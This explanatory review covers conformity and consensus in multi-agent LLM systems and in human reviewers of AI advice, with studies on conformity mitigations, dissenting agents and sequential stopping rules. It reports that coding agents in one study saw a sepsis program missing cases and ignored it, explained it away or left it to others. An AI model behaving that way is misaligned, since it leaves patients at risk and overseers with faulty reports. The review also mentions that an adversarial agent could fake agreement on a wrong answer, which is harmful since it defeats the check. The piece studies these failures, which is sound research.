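One participant said of the advisers' majority, "I felt I had to go along," while another treated the advice as votes to count. Counting votes is sensible, but the trees had all learned from the same pool of 500 cases, so three matching predictions were probably weaker evidence than three independent ones.

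### Opposition that grows during a conversation

In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) examined how agreement affects people as it develops. They had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss two statements with three GPT-4o agents. One statement was factual, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and the other was a matter of opinion, such as whether customers must always tip. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 at the start and after each of four rounds.

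In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. The last group also began with one opponent, but a second agent changed sides in round three and the third in round four.

The three groups' confidence changed by similar amounts on matters of opinion. The table shows the average rise in confidence on factual statements, calculated from Lee and Lee's published statistical model.

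| Agents | Rise after round two | Rise after round four |
|---|---|---|
| Three opponents throughout | 15 points | 22 points |
| One opponent throughout | 7 points | 14 points |
| One opponent, growing to three | 18 points | 28 points |

By the end, growing opposition had raised confidence by 14 points more than a lone opponent had, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations, usually considered a medium to large effect. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) suggests that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the information is the same.

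The experiment only weakly supports that explanation. No agent had changed sides by the end of round two, so the last two groups in the table had received the same treatment up to then. The gap between them was already 11 points, though not yet statistically significant. After that, confidence rose by 10 points in the group with growing opposition and by 7 points in each of the other groups. Most of the final gap may therefore have come from chance differences between the participants.

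The evidence that an immediate majority raises confidence early is also inconclusive. After round two, confidence had moved up or down by about 29 points on average with three opponents and 17 points with one, a difference of 0.80 standard deviations. The net gain was 15 points with three opponents and 7 with one, but that difference was too uncertain to establish an effect.

A rise in confidence also doesn't mean the agents persuaded anyone, since participants rated their confidence in whatever view they held at the time. Some became surer of their original view after arguing with the agents. Others distrusted the agents' unanimity, and one said it "looked coordinated or scripted". The measures of change don't show whether participants moved towards the right answer.

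In Lee and Lee's experiment, more opponents also meant more opposing messages, so it can't separate the effect of the number of speakers from the effect of what they said. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, kept the content constant and found that several agents put more social pressure on people and shifted their opinions further than one agent did.

### Explanations that increase reliance

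The way a single adviser explains its prediction can also influence a reviewer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people each made 20 predictions about either a person's income or whether a student would pass a course. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while the others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

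The explanations made people rely on the AI more but had no measurable effect on accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The persuasive style had a similar effect that was just short of statistical significance. The extreme style had a smaller effect, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing. Having an explanation seems to have mattered more than how forceful it was.

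People also followed wrong predictions more often, so accuracy didn't improve. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Participants who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

Marusich and colleagues found no evidence that explanations changed the link between confidence and accuracy. They measured whether people were more often right when they felt more confident, so the result doesn't rule out overconfidence. In a 2025 study they cite, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people tended to overestimate a language model's accuracy when it explained its answers.

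Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down without making them more accurate. Of the 80 people in each group, 24 were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its prediction and 25 when they also saw a neutral explanation, compared with 18 and 19 in the two persuasive groups. That difference could be due to chance.

### Iran Air Flight 655

People can also reject accurate machine data in favor of a story they already believe. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner to Dubai. About 290 people died. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, reconstructed the seven-minute flight from the ship's recorded data in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

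The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About three minutes later, a crew member reported an identification signal that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner never sent that signal. The operator had left his equipment pointed at the airfield while the airliner moved away, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

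The crew then labeled the airliner "F-14" on a large shared screen. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the label stayed. The plane's altitude might have made the crew doubt the label, but the shared screen could not show it. It was available only on individual consoles.

The ship's system correctly showed the aircraft climbing throughout. The crew broadcast its rising altitude in their radio warnings, from 4,000 feet to 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. But in the last minute before the captain fired, a crew member whose job was to pass on tactical information repeatedly reported that it was descending. The captain's air-warfare adviser relayed this without checking his own console, and later said he "had no reason to doubt them". When the first missile left the ship, the aircraft was at almost 13,000 feet and still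 climbing.

Fogarty consulted Navy medical specialists about the mismatch between the data and the crew's reports. From their advice, he concluded that the crew member had apparently distorted the information without realizing it, to fit a scenario he already believed. The investigation's term for this is "scenario fulfillment". It closely resembles narrative pressure, because a descent seemed natural to someone who believed a fighter was attacking.

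Fogarty also allowed for simpler explanations. The crew member might have reported only the distance to the aircraft, which was decreasing, and others might have mistaken it for altitude. Or he might have confused the two figures on his display. The recorded data can't show which of these happened.

Agreement among the crew made the mistake harder to notice. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that three others supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but that it wasn't clear they had reached that conclusion independently. The captain of another American ship, USS Sides, had separately judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because of its course relative to his ship.

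Other apparent signs of an attack were also weak evidence. The aircraft was heading towards the Vincennes, but the ship was only about a mile from the center line of the civilian air route, so an ordinary airliner would have done the same. It didn't answer the warnings, but its pilot was busy with the climb and probably wasn't listening to that frequency.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive by itself, whereas General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought it might have been pivotal. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system. But the system couldn't identify the type of aircraft, so he would still have had to make a judgment even with accurate data.

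The mistake also reached the public when Crowe initially announced that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Making a review worth its cost

A reviewer who shares the system's errors costs as much as one who catches them. For a mistake that costs *W* and a review that costs *L*, the threshold of 1 − *L*/*W* for acting without review assumes a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer catches only a share *c* of mistakes, without spoiling any right answers, the threshold falls to

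1 − *L*/(*cW*).

If a mistake costs as much as twenty reviews, a perfect reviewer saves money as long as the verdicts are right less than 95% of the time. For a reviewer who catches only a fifth of the mistakes, this threshold drops to 75%. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's income task caught about a fifth, at best, when the advice was unanimous and wrong. The unanimous verdicts in Kohli's study were right 90.9% of the time, so a company would save money by sending them to a perfect reviewer but lose money by sending them to one who catches a fifth of the mistakes. It would need to improve the review before relying on it.

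One way to preserve reviewers' independent judgment is to have them record an answer before they see the models' verdict, and to keep that answer. Tsuchiya and Baba had every participant answer first, so their experiment can't show whether this improves the final decision. But final answers matched a unanimous panel of three 91% to 97% of the time, so a reviewer's approval after seeing the verdict is weak confirmation. The first answer still shows where the reviewer disagreed, much as agents' first votes show disagreement when they are used to decide which cases to defer.

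The reviewer should also see any dissent and the reasons for it. Three advisers seem to be enough, and a near-even split is better treated as a reason to gather more evidence than as a result. Lee and Lee propose showing whether agents share tools, memory or sources. They haven't tested this idea, but a similar prompt helped people in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment.

Telling reviewers how uncertain a prediction is may be more useful than giving them a persuasive explanation. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiment, in which people made better decisions when shown a prediction's uncertainty than when shown the prediction alone. A neutral explanation may still help a reviewer understand or challenge a decision, but the company should check whether the explanation also makes wrong predictions more convincing.

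The Vincennes case supports showing the reviewer the facts that could overturn the conclusion. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to the large screens. Crowe suggested showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and having a senior officer confirm any report that changed the picture just before firing. Similarly, the insurer could put the original receipt and its date next to the models' verdict and have the handler check them before approving a large payment. An enforced delay could give the handler time for that check, but the slower decisions in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues show that extra time alone doesn't make people more accurate.

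## Can agents resist a crowd and still learn from it?

A reviewer who shares the agents' mistakes can't correct them, so some developers try to stop mistakes from spreading between agents. The obvious method is to tell each agent to trust its own judgment, but an agent that is wrong may then ignore peers who are right.

Resistance is how often an agent keeps a right answer when its peers all give the same wrong one. Receptivity is how often it gives up a wrong answer when its peers all give the right one. An agent that always follows the group has perfect receptivity and no resistance. An agent that never changes its answer has the reverse, so researchers who measure only resistance will mistake its stubbornness for a solution to conformity.

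### Six methods, two measures

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured how well 23 open-weight models resist a crowd that is wrong and learn from one that is right. Each model first answered a question alone. It then saw the question again with the same scripted answer from four "other AI assistants". That answer was wrong if the model had been right, and right if the model had been wrong.

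The questions came from MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), GPQA (science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options). With no countermeasure, models switched to the group's wrong answer on 22.8% of the questions they had got right in MMLU, 54.8% in GPQA and 71.0% in SimpleQA.

The table shows the percentage-point change in resistance, then in receptivity, for each of six methods. *Conformity in Large Language Models* proposed the first two methods, and *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) proposed the next two. Hussain and Nielbo added the last two.

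| Method | What changes for the agent | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One peer disagrees with the rest and gives a different wrong answer | +1.5, −3.7 | −0.7, −3.7 | +0.1, −1.0 |
| Question distillation | It must focus on the question and ignore how peers framed their answers | +5.1, −5.8 | +3.9, −5.4 | +1.8, −0.5 |
| Empowered persona | The prompt calls it a confident, independent expert | +4.5, −9.5 | +8.0, −10.8 | +5.4, −6.4 |
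| Reflection | It must reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9, −15.3 | +8.3, −16.0 | +10.0, −8.0 |
| Anchored reconsideration | It may change its answer only for a specific reason | +4.9, −10.7 | +4.6, −11.2 | +5.1, −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | It must work through the question before answering | +2.6, +2.2 | +4.7, −10.0 | +5.9, −7.3 |

Of the methods from earlier papers, reflection produced the most resistance, but on MMLU it lowered receptivity by almost two points for every point of resistance it added. When we plot receptivity against resistance, the first five methods and the untreated models fall close to a straight downward line on each question set. Six data points are not many, but the same downward slope appeared within nearly every individual model.

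The likely reason is that the agent has only its own answer and its peers' answers to go on. An instruction can make it favor one over the other, but it can't help the agent tell whether a confident peer is right or wrong. Hussain and Nielbo wrote anchored reconsideration to avoid favoring either side, but it still lost about two points of receptivity for each point of resistance it gained on the two multiple-choice sets.

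Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the lone agent is right when it disagrees with a united group. By the MMLU figures, reflection makes the agent more accurate only if it is right in more than 66% of the disputes where one side is right. For question distillation, the threshold is 53%. If five models each judge 70% of insurance claims correctly and make independent errors, the four are right in 93% of four-to-one splits, so telling the fifth to stand firm would mostly preserve its mistakes. The instruction makes more sense for a strong model working with weak ones, or when the others are likely to share an error.

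*Wavering Oracles* (2026) combines the two qualities into one score, the share of wrong answers that good advice corrects minus the share of right answers that bad advice overturns. An agent that never changes its answer and an agent that always follows advice both score zero. On Hussain and Nielbo's MMLU figures, models score 34.5 points untreated, 27.1 with reflection and 39.3 when they reason first.

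### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, argue that agreement among peers misleads models more than it corrects them. They showed four small open-weight models the answers of six scripted peers. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. When all six agreed on a wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6% in the baseline. When all six gave the right answer, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7%.

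This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The right answer already had the most votes in the baseline, so some of the correction had happened before the other three peers joined. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model gets wrong are likely to be harder.

Hussain and Nielbo's larger models showed the opposite pattern on all three question sets. On MMLU, for example, they corrected 59.6% of their wrong answers when the group was right, and abandoned 22.8% of their right answers when the group was wrong. So it is too early to treat the claim in the title of Qu and colleagues' paper as a general rule.

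Their experiment does support a trade-off between resisting a wrong group and learning from a right one. Asking models to reflect reduced the share of right answers lost to a wrong group from 63.9% to 41.2%, but it also reduced how often a right group corrected them, from 52.7% to 33.4%. Models often returned to their first answer.

### When the agent can work out the answer

Reasoning first was the only method that raised both resistance and receptivity, and it did so only on MMLU, where neither average gain was statistically significant. Hussain and Nielbo then divided the exam into 20 subjects whose answers a model can usually derive, such as mathematics, physics and accounting, and 37 that depend on recall. In the derivable subjects, reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In the recall subjects, it changed neither by more than about a percentage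 point.

Deriving an answer helps a model because it provides evidence independent of its peers, which can support or contradict them. This only works if the model can complete the derivation. Many GPQA questions can be answered by derivation, but these models got only 36.9% right on their own, and a failed derivation doesn't show who is right. The answers to SimpleQA questions can't be derived.

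Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models resist a crowd best where they can check the answer themselves. Across MMLU's 57 subjects, models conformed much less in subjects where they were more accurate (a correlation of −0.92), while a model's size made no difference. Some of this correlation arises because correct answers are more often lucky guesses in subjects where accuracy is low, and a model has little reason to stick to a guess. Being able to check an answer also helps only if the model does so. When models answered without reasoning, they resisted the crowd less in subjects where answers can be derived (70.7%) than in subjects that rely on recall (76.3%).

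Hussain and Nielbo drew the split after seeing their results, so it needs a test on new questions, though a second rater who knew only the rule agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects. The estimate of the gain in receptivity is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, found that reasoning can make things worse. Their agents each held some of the clues to a problem and had to pool them. Mansuri and colleagues describe the discussion with three rates. The withholding rate, *c*, is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. The rate *a* is how often it then adopts that answer privately, and γ (gamma) is the net rate at which hearing dissent corrects agents. In each round, a small minority with the right answer grows or shrinks by a factor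 of

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The minority grows only if *c* is below γ/(γ + *a*), which is 55% when *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6. With these values, the minority grows by 16% a round if agents withhold dissent 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% if they withhold it 70% of the time.

Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and made discussion more useful. But making agents always state their private answer improved only one of four models, GPT-4o mini. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

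Switching reasoning off also made discussion more useful, because reasoning models more often privately adopted the majority's answer. They tended to share only clues that supported their own answer. This is compatible with Hussain and Nielbo's result, since an agent without the decisive clue can't work out the answer however long it reasons.

### Appointing someone to disagree

A single dissenter can weaken a crowd's influence, but with language models this seems to work only when the dissenter is right. When one of Hussain and Nielbo's four scripted peers gave the right answer and the other three agreed on a wrong one, conformity fell from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU and from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA. A devil's advocate who gave a different wrong answer had almost no effect on resistance.

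People seem to respond differently. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that even a challenger who is wrong frees people from the majority's influence, as long as the challenger sincerely disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by Nemeth in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each learned that two others shared their preference for a low sum. In some groups, a third person argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter made the same arguments, but the devil's advocate mostly led participants to think of more support for their original view.

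In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter found more and better solutions than groups with any version of the devil's advocate. These experiments measured people's thoughts and solutions, so they don't show that sincere dissent leads to right answers more often.

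*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a "catfish agent", an appointed dissenter for teams of medical AI agents. The name comes from putting a catfish in a tank of sardines to keep them moving. The catfish agent watches for "silent agreement", in which the other agents settle on a diagnosis without discussing it, and then challenges them. It challenges them more forcefully when they have agreed more quickly and less critically, and it has more freedom on harder cases.

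On difficult MedQA questions, GPT-4o agents were right 36% of the time without the catfish agent and 50% with it. The best other way of organizing the same model scored 48%, a much smaller difference. In cases of intermediate difficulty, silent agreement fell from 62% to 17% with the catfish agent.

Dissent was also more likely to help because the questions were difficult. GPT-4o alone answered only 32% of them correctly, so most of the answers a dissenter could change were wrong. On easier questions, a dissenter would mostly challenge correct answers. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many correct answers the dissenter overturned.

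In Wang and colleagues' example of this risk, a team treating a woman with kidney disease was choosing between the right drug and a similar one. The catfish agent argued for a different drug, and the team adopted it. A second team then returned to the right answer. Unlike Hussain and Nielbo's devil's advocate, the catfish agent gives medical reasons, so it can add information when those reasons are good.

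### When no agent checks the whole

A team of agents can also fail without any agent changing another's answer, if each does its own part and none checks the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams of one manager agent and eight coding agents, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

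The program was supposed to catch 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict, because even a program that treated only patients with sepsis would cost about $1,445 per patient if it caught 27 of the 28 cases in the test set of 100. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore measured which goal the agents favored, using the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score.

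With Claude Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 points lower than a single agent. The gap was 35 to 36 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other Claude models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 to 17 points.

The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team. The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The safety specification was a document the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

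| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Specification and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Combining the specification and the lead was the most reliable. The lead alone worked well on the sepsis task but not on the news task, and the gain from group chat on the sepsis task was not statistically significant. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

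Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen that it missed sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. In the Mythos Preview runs, teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the problem and ignored it, explained it away, or said that another agent should fix it. Keeping to their assigned tasks left no agent responsible for the whole program, though doing so is often sensible in other settings.

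Once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviors, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24.1 to 3.9 points. On the news task, the behaviors explained only 16% of the gap. The researchers observed the behaviors rather than assigning them, so these results don't prove that the behaviors caused the gaps.

The lead and the specification seem to work differently. Teams with a lead tested more and found more problems, so the lead gave them information they had lacked. The specification barely changed how much teams tested and seems to have made agents more cautious. Caution raises spending here, because a program that treats more patients costs more.

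### Checks from outside the conversation

Telling an agent to be independent, to reflect or to demand a reason mainly changes how stubborn it is. A completed derivation, a test on real data or a dissenter with better evidence adds information that can show which side is right. Hussain and Nielbo expect that searching documents or using a software tool would help agents both resist wrong answers and accept right ones, even when the model can't derive the answer itself, but they haven't tested this.

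Agents can follow a wrong message even when they have the evidence to answer correctly. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave agents the material they needed to answer a question, along with a message from another agent. Of the questions that agents answered correctly without the message, they got 11% wrong with it, and up to 32% for some combinations of model and task. Annotators found that agents cited the relevant evidence and then followed the message anyway. Answering before reading the message didn't protect agents when the message was wrong.

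Pointing to the exact error in the message helped most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help. But the researchers already knew where the errors were, while a working system would have to find them.

Hiding suspicious messages has the same difficulty. It helped when the message was wrong but lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points when the message was right. On a database task where 61% of messages were wrong, hiding messages helped overall only if at least 66% of the hidden ones were wrong. On a task where 13% were wrong, that threshold was 94%. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller to choose which peers each model reads, and rewards it when the final answer is right. The controller can therefore use what it learned from questions with known answers, information that an instruction to stand firm can't provide.

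A check also has to come early enough and carry enough weight. *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, in which seven models judged computer programs, also tested replacing one model's vote with the result of running some of the tests. When this was done before the models saw one another's verdicts, it corrected the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 substitutions. After one round of debate, it changed no decisions, because a single vote can change only a four-to-three decision and almost none of those were left.

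A program that fails a valid test is wrong however many models approve it, so a failed test should settle the matter instead of counting as one vote in seven. Passing some of the tests is weaker evidence. The insurer could likewise check the tow-truck receipt with the towing company before the models compare verdicts. If the company has no record of the job, the insurer could send the claim to a person, even if all three models call it genuine.

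## When should a system act on agreement, and when should it wait?

A call to the towing company delays the claim, so the insurer needs a rule for when the evidence is strong enough to pay without calling. The statistician Abraham Wald studied a similar problem in the 1940s. He worked out how a factory inspector could test goods one at a time and stop as soon as the results were clear.

### Wald's sequential test

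Wald's sequential probability ratio test is a method for choosing between two hypotheses, such as whether a claim is genuine or false. The tester multiplies the odds that the claim is genuine by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. The tester accepts the claim if the odds reach an upper threshold, rejects it if they fall to a lower one, and otherwise collects more evidence.

The thresholds depend on how many errors the tester will tolerate. If α is the acceptable chance of accepting a false claim and β the acceptable chance of rejecting a true one, the upper threshold is (1 − β)/α and the lower one is β/(1 − α). When both are 1%, the thresholds are 99 to 1 in favor and 99 to 1 against.

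Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1 and each vote has a likelihood ratio of 2. Six matching votes bring the odds to 64 to 1, and a seventh brings them to 128 to 1, which is enough for the system to act. An opposing vote halves the odds, so when votes are mixed, one side needs a lead of seven. If the votes are independent and each is right two times in three, reaching that lead takes about 21 votes on average. A panel of fixed size would need about 50 votes for the same error rate, because it keeps voting on cases that are already clear.

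Now suppose five of the seven voters copied the first two. The copies add no evidence, so the true odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Copying also makes the system stop sooner. In the insurer's line of agents, a cascade starts after 3.6 verdicts on average, and five copied verdicts then bring the lead to seven. The system would act after about nine verdicts instead of 21, so it would get one decision in five wrong instead of fewer than one in a hundred.

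Wald's method can handle copying if the ratio for each vote measures how much more probable that vote is when the claim is true than when it is false, given the votes already cast. To estimate these ratios, a company needs past cases with known answers and a record of what each voter saw before voting. A rougher correction is to use the effective number of votes instead of the actual number.

### Adding the cost of a mistake

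Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of 50, while waiting causes a loss of 1 and reveals the truth. At odds of 128 to 1 that the action is right, the chance of a mistake is 1 in 129 and the expected loss from acting is about 0.4, so the system should act. At 4 to 1, the chance of a mistake is 1 in 5 and the expected loss is 10, so it should wait. If the system counts the five copies as evidence, it treats odds of 4 to 1 as 128 to 1 and accepts an expected loss of 10 to avoid a loss of 1.

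The table shows how the threshold changes with the cost of a mistake when waiting still costs 1.

| Cost of a wrong action | Confidence needed to act | Odds | Matching independent votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 3 to 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 to 1 | 4 |
| 50 | 98% | 49 to 1 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 10 |

In the insurer's cascade, the odds never rise above 4 to 1 however many agents join, so they can reach only the threshold in the top row.

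Waiting is seldom certain to reveal the truth. The less likely it is to do so, the lower the threshold for acting, just as with a reviewer who catches only some mistakes. At odds of 4 to 1, with the costs above, waiting is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of revealing the truth. If it has no chance, the system makes the same decision later.

### Stopping once enough agents agree

Many multi-agent systems wait for every agent in every round, which makes them slow. On AIME mathematics problems, Ruan and colleagues found that the fastest of three models took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 371. Their system, Aegean, stops as soon as enough agents agree. With its default settings for three agents, it works as follows:

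1. Each agent answers the question separately.
2. A coordinator collects answers and reasoning from a majority of the agents, without waiting for the rest, and sends them to everyone.
3. Each agent revises its answer.
4. If at least two agents give the same answer for two rounds in a row, the system returns it and cancels any unfinished work. Otherwise the agents revise again, for up to five rounds.

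Ruan and colleagues ran real models on artificial streams of questions and measured the delays. Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times as fast as a system that waited for every agent, and its accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of that system's. It was 20 times as fast on AIME problems at the heaviest load, when compared with a system that ran up to six rounds. With commercial models, Aegean was 2.7 to 6.2 times as fast.

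Stopping at the first agreement was too early. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy was 85% when agreement had to last one round and about 98% when it had to last two. Requiring three or four rounds took longer and added no accuracy. The second round may have helped because it let agents read a correct solution they hadn't found themselves, while later rounds gave them little new to read.

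Agreement that lasts two rounds can still be wrong. Ruan and colleagues prove that answers never get worse from one round to the next, but the proof assumes that an agent who reads several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own test doesn't support this. DeepSeek-R1 solved 70% of the AIME problems and passed its reasoning to a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. Llama should then have reached at least 70%, but its accuracy rose from 3% to 54%. The assumption also conflicts with the debates that Hao and colleagues ran, in which discussion turned as many majority answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

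Aegean counts matching answers but doesn't estimate how often they are right, so it is best suited to tasks where a company has already checked that lasting agreement is reliable. Nguyen and colleagues' medical system made a similar saving by skipping consultation when the first votes agreed.

### Testing whether agreement is informative

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applies Wald's test to agreement among agents. After each round of debate, a judge model scores how closely the agents' positions match, from 0 to 1. The system then updates the odds that the debate has usefully converged by comparing how probable that score is in debates that have and in debates that haven't. It stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way, returning the agents' answer if the odds favor convergence and reporting no consensus if they don't. If the odds reach neither threshold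 within eight rounds, it returns the best answer available and marks it as unsettled.

In Morandi's worked example, a first-round score of 0.85 gives odds of 111 to 1 in favor, and a score of 0.20 gives odds of about 51 to 1 against. Either score ends the debate at once. A score near 0.5 leaves the odds almost even, so the agents debate for another round.

Morandi reports both simulated and measured results, and they differ. In the simulation, Morandi drew the scores from two assumed distributions, one for debates with useful convergence and one for debates without it. The rule stopped after 2.4 to 2.6 rounds on average, about half as many as a fixed five-round debate, and classified 98% of the debates correctly. But Morandi had chosen the distributions to produce a planned number of rounds. The simulation therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that real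 debates meet them.

Even in the simulation, the method's error rate rose from under 2% to about 7% when each score was strongly correlated with the one before. Such correlation could easily occur in a real debate, where agents often restate their positions.

The measured results come from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answering up to 200 questions from each of two sets. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge.

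| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.1 |
| MMLU | One vote, no debate | 94.4% | 3 |
| MMLU | Five rounds of debate | 93.8% | 15 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 32 |

The sequential test used about a quarter as many calls as the full debate on GSM8K but twice as many on MMLU, because it reached the eight-round limit on 99.5% of the MMLU questions. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. A single vote used the fewest calls on both sets and was no less accurate, so the test mostly saved calls by shortening an unnecessary debate.

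On MMLU, agreement had almost no value as evidence. In the questions that Morandi used to set up the test, the judge's average score was 0.95 when the agents ended on a wrong answer and 0.93 when they ended on a right one. Because the scores were so similar, the odds hardly changed. A company could discover this problem with a small set of calibration debates before applying the rule to the rest of its cases. Morandi considers this warning the most useful thing the method provides.

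However, the calibration is based on few errors. Morandi used 40 questions from each set. At the accuracy in the table, those would include two or three wrong answers on MMLU and probably none or one on GSM8K. A company would need many more known mistakes to learn what agreement on a wrong answer looks like in its own cases.

Morandi also acknowledges that an adversarial agent could produce convincing agreement on a wrong answer, in which case the rule would stop quickly and return it, but he did not test this. The same failure can happen without an adversary. On GSM8K, the rule found consensus on 98% of the questions, almost always in the first round, so some of its six wrong answers must have come from quick agreement on a mistake.

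### Keeping every plausible answer

A system can also wait to act until the evidence rules out all but one answer. *From Debate to Decision*, by Wang and colleagues, does this with conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to turn confidence scores into a set of plausible answers.

Suppose an insurer has 99 old cases with known answers and wants the set of answers it keeps to include the right one 95% of the time. For each old case, it records the average probability that its models gave to the right answer. It uses the fifth lowest of these 99 averages, say 12%, as the cutoff. For a new case, it keeps every answer with an average probability of at least 12%.

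If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of reaching the cutoff. This holds even if the models are badly overconfident, because the cutoff is based on how they performed on real cases.

The system keeps only the answers that reach a cutoff, and what it does next depends on how many remain. If the models give one answer 92% and no other answer more than 5%, only the first remains and the system acts on it. If they give two answers 70% and 20%, both remain and a person chooses between them. If no answer reaches the cutoff, the system treats the case as an anomaly and requests a full review.

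In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the cutoff fell after the debate in seven of the eight subjects, which means that on the panel's worst questions, the models' average probability for the right answer became even lower. In mathematics, the cutoff stayed between 25% and 30%. In law, it fell from 2% to 0.3%, so an answer needed an average probability of only 0.3% to stay in the set, and the average set held almost seven of the ten options.

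The table compares the rule with one that stops as soon as all the agents agree. Both accuracy columns cover answers settled before the final round.

| Subject | Questions the conformal rule answered | Accuracy, conformal rule | Accuracy, stopping on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| Physics | 87% | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Engineering | 53% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Law | 6% | 90.0% | 67.9% |

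Wang and colleagues point out that the conformal rule was more accurate mainly because it left the doubtful questions unanswered. The results were measured on real models, but no person reviewed the unanswered questions. How much the whole system gains depends on how many mistakes human reviewers would catch.

The 95% guarantee applies to the sets as a whole, so sets with a single answer can be wrong more than 5% of the time. Sets with many options almost always include the right one, which raises the overall rate. Suppose half of the sets contain every option and the other half contain a single answer. If 10% of the single answers were wrong, 95% of all the sets would still include the right answer. A company that wants its automatic decisions to be right 95% of the time has to measure those decisions separately.

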